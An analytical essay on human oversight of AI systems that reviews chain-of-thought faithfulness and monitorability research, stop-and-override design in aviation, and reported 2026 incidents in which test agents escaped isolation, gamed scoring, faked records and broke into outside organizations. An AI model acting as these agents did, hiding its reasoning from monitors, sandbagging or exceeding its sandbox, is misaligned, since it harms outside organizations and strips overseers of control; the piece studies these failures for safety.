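| Gain in accuracy over the first 20 rounds | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The extra information helped everyone, but it helped people less if they could read the AI's reasoning. Short explanations reduced the benefit about as much as long ones. Having people decide alone first, a common remedy for overreliance, did not prevent the problem. The task was artificial, with a formula to determine who deserved the job, and experts in a real workplace might give more weight to their own knowledge. Still, the participants were in much the same position as the plant operator whose technician has just told her that the flow through a valve looks normal. A persuasive account of the AI's evidence could lead her to give too little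 weight to the technician's report.

### Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The chain of thought is faithful if it includes what led the model to its answer. A good argument for an answer can still be unfaithful. Kim and colleagues point out that a model's explanation usually gives reasons why the answer is right, which may differ from how the model reached it.

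Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the question and checking whether the stated reasons reflect the change. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint, so more detail was not a sign of honesty.

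Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down, but it is less able to leave out important steps when it has to work through a long problem in its chain of thought. So these percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent's account of a complex job is wrong, but they show that a plausible account can omit the deciding factor.

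A team can run the same kind of test on its own system. Suppose an AI blocks the furniture payment and gives the new delivery address as its reason. An engineer can replay the case 50 times with the new address and 50 times with the customer's old one. If the AI blocks the payment 46 times in the first set and 45 in the second, the address probably made little difference. This doesn't prove that the AI's explanation was false, because the address and the amount might each have been enough reason to block the payment. To check, the engineer would have to change the amount as well.

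### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Safety teams also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well someone reading its reasoning can detect what it is doing. A chain of thought can leave out much and still be useful for this if it includes signs of the behaviour the team is looking for. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

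OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. The Stack quotes the model's system card, the longer safety report, as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

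These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide its behaviour, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it would do it unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides a second message in innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

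That last comparison is hard to interpret because, if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, a less monitorable model would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a related warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also concludes that it needs ways to audit a model other than reading its reasoning.

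Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

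### What an operator can conclude from an explanation

A feature explanation gives the operator a reasonable idea of what the detector reacted to. She can check it against the raw readings, then look for facts the detector didn't have, such as the house purchase. A diagnosis gives her the best of the causes that somebody listed. The strongest check is to act on it and see whether the trouble stops, or to take a measurement the diagnosis didn't use, for example with a handheld humidity meter.

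An AI's account of its own reasons can be a useful lead, but it deserves less weight than logs or replays. If an agent reports that it deleted a database because a backup existed, the operator can check the storage system for the backup and the server's log for whether the agent looked for one before the deletion or only afterwards. Neither record can show everything that influenced the agent, so for an important case the team would also need replays with the backup removed.

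The checks have to be independent of the explanation. A second AI that reads the first one's account and finds it convincing adds little evidence, because the same persuasive writing may have influenced both it and the operator. Sources that the AI cites are better evidence only if someone opens them.

The operator also needs to keep in mind what she knows that the AI doesn't. Chen and colleagues suggest tests of systems that ask people for such knowledge before making a recommendation, or that let people interrupt to ask whether the AI has considered a particular fact. Until someone runs those tests, she can take a simple precaution by writing down these facts before she reads the AI's reasoning and rereading them before she decides.

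For the furniture purchase, the bank could call the customer. It should use the phone number it had on file before the purchase, since a thief could have supplied the one on the order.

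## Who decides and who may stop the work

An operator who suspects that an AI is about to do damage must be able to stop it immediately. In such moments, high-reliability organizations let anyone halt operations and give authority to whoever knows most about the problem. Halting work doesn't require the expertise that directing it does. For example, a sailor who sees a loose tool on the flight deck can stop a landing without knowing how to fly.

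An AI on the team could in principle both make decisions and stop the work. Dietterich proposed in his Canberra talk that it should abort the mission and switch to a "safe backup plan" if the people's teamwork is breaking down. The person with the relevant expertise would still choose the course of action and decide what to delegate to the AI. In return for its autonomy, the AI would have to act for the team's goals, keep people informed, and hand back control when it could no longer do so.

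This leaves open what happens if the AI halts the work because it judges the expert overconfident, and the expert disagrees. As on a carrier, the work could stop first and the two could argue afterward, as long as only a person with the proper authority can restart it. If the AI could also block the restart, it would have the final say.

Mistaken stops by an AI also need different treatment from those by a sailor, because an AI has no career to worry about and only its design limits how often it stops the work. The team has to count the AI's false stops and adjust it, or people will look for ways to switch it off.

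### Stopping, overriding and taking over

Stopping halts an action or a whole job. Overriding replaces one decision while the same person or machine stays in control. Taking over transfers control of the task. At the chemical plant, an AI stops the work if it shuts off the pump that fills the tank. It overrides the operator if it cancels her command to open a valve, and it takes over if it then runs the valves itself. An AI needs only evidence of danger to stop the work, but to take over it also has to know how to run the plant.

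People need the same powers over the AI, along with the knowledge to use them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce an AI system's risks. It warns that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In 2003, for example, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British fighter jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both men aboard. The battery's crew could have withheld fire, but they were new to the equipment and had lost radio contact with other teams, according to Dietterich, so they had little basis for overruling the machine.

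### The F-16's ground-collision system

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that flying into the ground has been the leading cause of death in F-16 fighter jets. Hard turns can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting the jets with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The system repeatedly predicts the path of this recovery, compares it with a stored terrain map, and waits until almost the last moment to act.

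To see how long it can wait, take a jet diving at 30° and 200 metres per second, which loses 100 metres of height every second. Suppose it needs one second to roll upright and then pulls out of the dive with a net acceleration of four times gravity. The height it loses is

100 + [200² / (4 × 9.8)] × (1 − cos 30°) = 237 metres

With a 50-metre safety margin, the software can wait until the jet is 287 metres above the ground. If it acted at 600 metres, it would take control about three seconds earlier, when a pilot on a low attack run might be about to pull up anyway.

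Engineers call an unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive intervention a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes a system that avoids nuisances by making the recovery as aggressive as the aircraft's limits allow and timing it so that the lowest point of the flight path just reaches the safety margin. Nuisances matter because a pilot who finds the system annoying can turn it off.

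The F-16's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the requirements. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, and the system must notify the pilot when one starts and ends. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It must also record every activation.

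By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a student over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the software pulled the jet up before the student could respond. Counting saves requires judging what would have happened otherwise, though there isn't much doubt when an unconscious pilot is in a dive.

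### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russians kept following the controller, while the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

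The controller was working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main phone lines and part of his collision-warning system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone. The first controller couldn't see the TCAS instructions to the pilots, so he repeated his own instruction to descend without knowing that it contradicted TCAS.

German investigators attributed the collision to the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's decision to follow his instruction instead of TCAS. They also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian aircraft's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had already narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's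 order that conflicted with TCAS.

The Überlingen collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed the same source of instructions, whether TCAS or the controller. TCAS was the better choice because it could coordinate the two aircraft and had more recent data than the controller's radar screen. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees, and that a controller who knows they are doing so must not try to change their path.

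Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe the general problem as separate human and machine decision loops that may run at different speeds. In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to a busy controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the AI or follow it blindly. They suggest tracing such failures through a diagram of the team's decisions before anyone builds the system. For Überlingen, such a diagram would have shown that TCAS advice never reached the controller's screen.

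### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots raised the nose with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them, and it did so more than 20 times. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

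The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. But their report left out important details, including how they had solved the problem. So the next crew had no help from the manual or from their colleagues' experience.

Before the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots how to respond. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. US investigators thought the crew should have controlled the aircraft's speed better, but switching off the software had still left the pilots with a task they could not physically perform.

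Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in 2020, compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors indicate that the nose is too high, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

### When machine intervention helped

| | Auto GCAS | TCAS at Überlingen | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Takes over for a few seconds | Advises both crews | Moves part of the tail, repeatedly if the reading stays high |
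| Protection against bad data | Stands down if a supporting system has failed | Its data were correct | None, since it relied on one sensor |
| What people knew | Pilots receive a notice when it starts and ends | Pilots had conflicting rules, and the controller couldn't see its advice | Pilots had no description of it before the first crash |
| How people could refuse | Interrupt it or turn it off | Ignore the advice | Cut the power and turn a wheel by hand |

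Auto GCAS acts against a narrow, undisputed danger when there is no time for discussion. It checks its supporting systems, shows the pilot what it is doing, and soon returns control. TCAS also had good data and a narrow task, but its advice was useful only if everyone knew whose instruction took priority. MCAS could act but had none of these safeguards.

By this standard, Dietterich's proposal that an AI should halt operations when it detects hubris or complacency looks weak. The AI can't measure either one reliably, and there is usually time to talk. The AI would do better to report what it has observed and stop only its own part of the work. Dietterich could reply that an overconfident team will ignore the report. If that happens, the AI could alert a supervisor outside the team. It should halt everyone's work only if the danger is specific and a stop is known to be safe.

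### Why stopping can be dangerous

The rule from the stuck-valve example applies to any stop. Stopping is justified only if the probability that something is wrong exceeds *S*/*H*, where *S* is the loss caused by stopping and *H* is the loss that stopping would prevent.

Sending a plane round for another landing attempt might do a thousandth as much harm as a crash, so a 0.1% chance of a crash justifies it. Stopping an operation halfway might do a fifth as much harm as the mistake the surgeon seems to be making, so an AI should stop the surgeon only if it estimates the chance of a mistake at more than 20%. Even then, someone has to be ready to look after the patient.

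A prepared fallback state reduces *S*, but a bad one can increase it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misidentified the kind of collision and began a standard pull-over manoeuvre, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but staying still would have been far safer here.

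A fallback state therefore has to meet several conditions:

- The system can reach it from wherever the work happens to be, in the time available.
- It doesn't depend on the part that has failed.
- It stays safe until somebody can take over.
- People can see that it is in force and know who may end it.
- The team has practised using it.

Software agents need this preparation as well. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original as it goes. If someone stops it after 600, neither database is complete. If the agent instead copies everything, checks the copies and only then deletes the originals, people can stop it at almost any point before the deletions and keep using the old database. The stop control also has to run on a system that the agent can't change. The EU's AI Act will require that people can bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a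 safe state", which is better than requiring only a stop button.

### Finding a way forward together

A fallback gives the team time to improvise. MAPGEN, the mixed-initiative planner that NASA used for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, shows one way to divide that work between people and software. Suppose a rover has 500 watt-hours to spend, and the scientists' plan needs 550. The software identifies the conflict, and a person decides whether to shorten a drive or use some of the battery's reserve. To overrule the software, the person has to relax a particular limit, so everyone can see which risk the team has accepted.

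Dietterich suggests that after a fault, the software could mark part of its model as unreliable and search for a plan that doesn't depend on that part. People may still have to think of the new approach. When one of Spirit's front wheels failed in 2006, engineers drove the rover backwards, dragging the failed wheel. A planner could check whether such a drive would exceed the power supply, but only if someone had first added this way of driving to its options.

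### How often coding agents and people interrupt each other

Coding agents provide the best current data on who stops whom. In one session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with such agents, a user asked the agent to change a project's introductory file. The agent started running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. The rate rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes the study. A turn is one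 stretch of work by the agent.

The higher interruption rate could mean that people learn to watch the agent and step in when necessary. But some of the interruptions may replace refusals, which the study counted differently. People who have switched approvals off can no longer refuse an action, so they have to interrupt to stop it.

The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. The software company Cosmic, reporting on the same study, says it did so in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted in 7.1%. These figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments, such as before deleting a folder, or only about minor choices, such as the colour of a button.

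People seem to keep more control over what to do than over how to do it. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan. The agent took about ten actions for each instruction.

### Approval becomes a habit

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects declined.

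Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. They acknowledge that the reviewers may have had good reason to trust the code more.

Developers who review code carefully do not always review an agent's actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The data are self-reported, so the true figures could be higher.

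Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a command so clearly dangerous that nobody had to judge whether approving it was reasonable. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

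Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have helped very little. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six (5%) of them. The testers did worse on these commands than on the rest, so their mistakes were not independent of the classifier's.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The experiment included only one dangerous command per session and doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

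Claude Code also has a fallback: after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user for approval. That could work poorly, given how the testers performed, although a user who has just seen three blocks has more reason to read the next request.

### Which actions should need approval?

Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, and needs 15 seconds to judge an action properly. Reviewing everything would take

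20 × 100 × 15 seconds = 8.3 hours

of work every hour. If only 1% of the actions need approval, the same person can review them in five minutes. Many current proposals therefore reserve approval for actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm possible** | Let the agent act and keep a log | Let it act within fixed limits, such as a spending cap |
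| **Serious harm possible** | Monitor it live, with a tested way to reverse the action | Require a person's approval beforehand |

Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organizations should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything outside limits the user has set. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, released in 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before critical changes and 57% when instructions were ambiguous.

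People may also be better at reviewing plans than single commands. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to take an action. Users may reject many plans over taste, so this doesn't prove that they notice more dangers. But a plan shows what the commands are meant to achieve, and a person can read it before the work is under way.

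The main weakness of these proposals is that a person or program has to sort the actions correctly. If the software labels an irreversible action harmless, no person sees it. Risk can also build up over several steps. If an agent copies customer data into a shared folder and makes the folder public an hour later, either step is reversible, but nobody can recall the data once a stranger has downloaded it.

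## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. In the two cases with detailed accounts, the agents were taking tests of hacking skill with the usual safeguards switched off, so these cases can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary products. They are more useful for judging the organizations around the agents, because the companies published what their staff knew and when.

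### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents found one another, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

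| Date | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages on a shared internal server during training, and reached the internet | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | An alert led responders to the run and its message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
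| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They rebuilt the server, and tests resumed |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
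| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to the ExploitGym runs and, a day later, to the link with Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It then invited two outside groups, the AI evaluation organization METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

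### Where the shared picture failed

OpenAI's staff and the agents had different pictures of the test, and both were wrong. Staff had set tasks that they assumed an agent could solve, but no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. According to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely than any other to come up there:

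(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47 times as likely

Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these and passed, because OpenAI did not check the transcripts to see how flags were obtained. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this supposed grader worked so they could get around it. Telling the agents the truth about the scoring might have kept them away from Hugging Face, but they would probably have cheated on the test instead.

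The two companies also lacked shared awareness of the incident. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source, while OpenAI had evidence of misbehaving agents but did not know where they had gone. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the companies made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack.

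### The warnings before the attack

None of the anomalies before the attack was subtle. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In Endsley's terms, perception was mostly adequate in June and early July, because the monitoring tools raised alerts and responders looked into them. Comprehension and projection were worse. The responders on 27 June found agents using a message board to work around the limits of a hacking test, but nobody seems to have asked what they might do next.

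The information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had in June. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July its existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This failure occurred within a single company, whereas in 1974 United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles was not passed on outside the airline.

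The server failure of 4 July was a near miss by Dietterich's definition. Agents had already reached the internet in earlier runs and now controlled an important server, so a small change in what they looked for could have led to an attack on an outside company. OpenAI studied the event, but as a fault in the server. Its engineers removed shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also erased the old messages.

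The fix did not change what the agents had learned. According to OpenAI's report, the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access were available. The day after tests resumed, its agents built a new board. An aircraft carrier's crew would recognize this as a simplified interpretation, because the responders had found a real defect, which made it easier to stop looking for another.

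This judgement is made with hindsight. OpenAI runs agents on a huge scale, and without a count of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, it's hard to tell how much these ones stood out at the time.

### How good the explanations were

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early accounts had made the agents look more innocent than they were. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models were simply completing a task and might not even have considered what they did cheating.

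The later accounts still differ about the motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring system was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, so the accounts may differ less than they seem to.

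OpenAI also attributes the agents' behaviour to their training. Some agents had earned rewards by copying hidden answers or using parts of their environment that were meant to be off limits, which made such behaviour more likely. Reviews of past training runs found that both kinds of behaviour had become more common as training went on. This explanation is more useful than a description of what the agents wanted, because it identifies something the company can change. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", because if training was making the behaviour more common, a similar incident was becoming more likely.

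Outsiders have only partly checked these explanations. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They could not question the research model, and their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

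The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records of actions that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more serious tampering would have been harder to find.

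One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that AI companies should give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. METR wants something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry could take weeks or months and would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work.

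### Who could have stopped the runs

The on-call staff of 27 June had an alert, knew which test had caused it, and advised against stopping. Suppose that halting the run would have cost $100,000 in lost work, and that a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. By the rule from the stuck-valve example, the threshold for stopping is then

100,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.5%

so the staff would have needed to be more than 99.5% sure that the run would not lead to a break-in. Tests are among the easiest kinds of work to stop, since no patient or passenger depends on them.

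Agents could also have raised the alarm. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none tried. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." At least one agent judged the attack malicious and so refused to join, but it didn't report the attack either.

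The agents had their own stop rule. They posted words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared work. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The rule was unreliable, and in one case an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. It also never put the agents in contact with anyone at OpenAI.

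### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. The six runs affected three organizations, and the earliest dated from April. In each, Claude had to find a flag on what was supposed to be a simulated network.

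| Who | What they took the environment to be | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular | A simulation without internet access | A misunderstanding between them had left the internet open, and neither noticed |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A simulation, and later a real company's systems | It continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Possibly the real internet, then a simulation again | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
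| An internal research model, one run | A simulation until late in the run | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

At the start of each run, Anthropic, Irregular and Claude all wrongly assumed that Claude had no internet access, which Anthropic had stated in its instructions to Claude. Staff could have found the error by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines before the run.

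The models responded differently to later evidence. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026. The year was in fact 2026, so the clock was no evidence of a simulation. In two runs, Opus 4.7 realized that the company was real but decided that it must be part of the exercise.

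Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the early part of each run, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognizing that its targets were real. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three separate incidents.

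The same stopping rule applies to a model that is unsure whether its target is real. Even a 5% chance that it is real would usually justify asking someone. But the model needs a way to ask, and the OpenAI agents thought they didn't have one.

Anthropic started its review and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It identified the three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organizations, except one that it had still not reached when it published. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

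### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after the company knew.

| Incident | Time from the company's discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The same day |
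| Anthropic's evaluations | Three days, for the organizations it could reach |
| Medicare portal | At least ten days |

A company can send a preliminary warning while it is still confirming what happened. Until the warning arrives, the owner of a system has no particular reason to search its logs for that date or to check whether anyone else has used the same route. OpenAI might have found the access sooner if the alert of 27 June, nine days later, had prompted it to search for other cases of agents reaching outside systems.

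### Can a possible hazard be a member of the team?

High-reliability theory assumes that team members want the same outcome and report honestly. Promising not to punish a sailor who reports a lost tool works because the sailor also doesn't want an aircraft to crash. That promise doesn't change the aim of an agent that is trying to get a passing score by any means.

People who see such an AI as a hazard can argue that the five practices depend on members who speak up when something is wrong, and that an AI with other aims may keep quiet in exactly those cases. It could also use information about its colleagues to avoid them and authority over the work to get its way. On this view, an organization should treat the AI like a reactor, with strong barriers, outside monitoring and a shutdown control that the AI can't reach.

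The Hugging Face attack supports this view. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had just a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none of them would was

0.99¹²⁰⁰ = 0.000006

or about six in a million. None of them did. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so a crowd of them gives much less protection than a crowd of people. The agents even had some of the habits of a high-reliability team. They specialized, shared what they learned, and warned one another after an experiment apparently ended one agent's run. These habits made them better at pursuing the wrong goal.

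The practices still apply to the people around the AI. The responders on 27 June could have rejected the easy explanation, passed on what they had found and stopped the run without trusting any agent. Containment depends on these habits too. Anthropic's supposedly sealed environment had an open connection that neither company noticed until July, and people who expected their barriers to fail would have been more likely to test them.

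I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it saves only half of Dietterich's proposal.

He wanted the AI to watch over the team as a fellow member, and nobody should rely on an AI for that if it might hide what it sees.

Organizations already give important jobs to people they don't fully trust. The US military doesn't let anyone work alone with a nuclear weapon, however good their record. An AI could have a similarly limited place on a team. People should check its warnings, since even a doubtful source can give a useful one. An AI with other aims might also raise false alarms as a distraction. People should give its silence no weight. If agents would be just as silent during an attack as on an ordinary day, people can't infer from their silence that no attack is under way.

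How much trust is reasonable also depends on the model and its setup. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. Anthropic's newest model stopped without being told to. Neither result is guaranteed to hold for the next version, so a team would have to test each new version before giving it the same role.

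### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model or models derived from it was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of those models. Staff had still missed a saved version, which they found and shut down on 29 July. Knight Capital's technician had similarly missed one server.

The company has since tightened its network controls and is extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. It claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but people received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The monitor also depends partly on agents' reasoning, and newer models such as Astra may reveal less of it.

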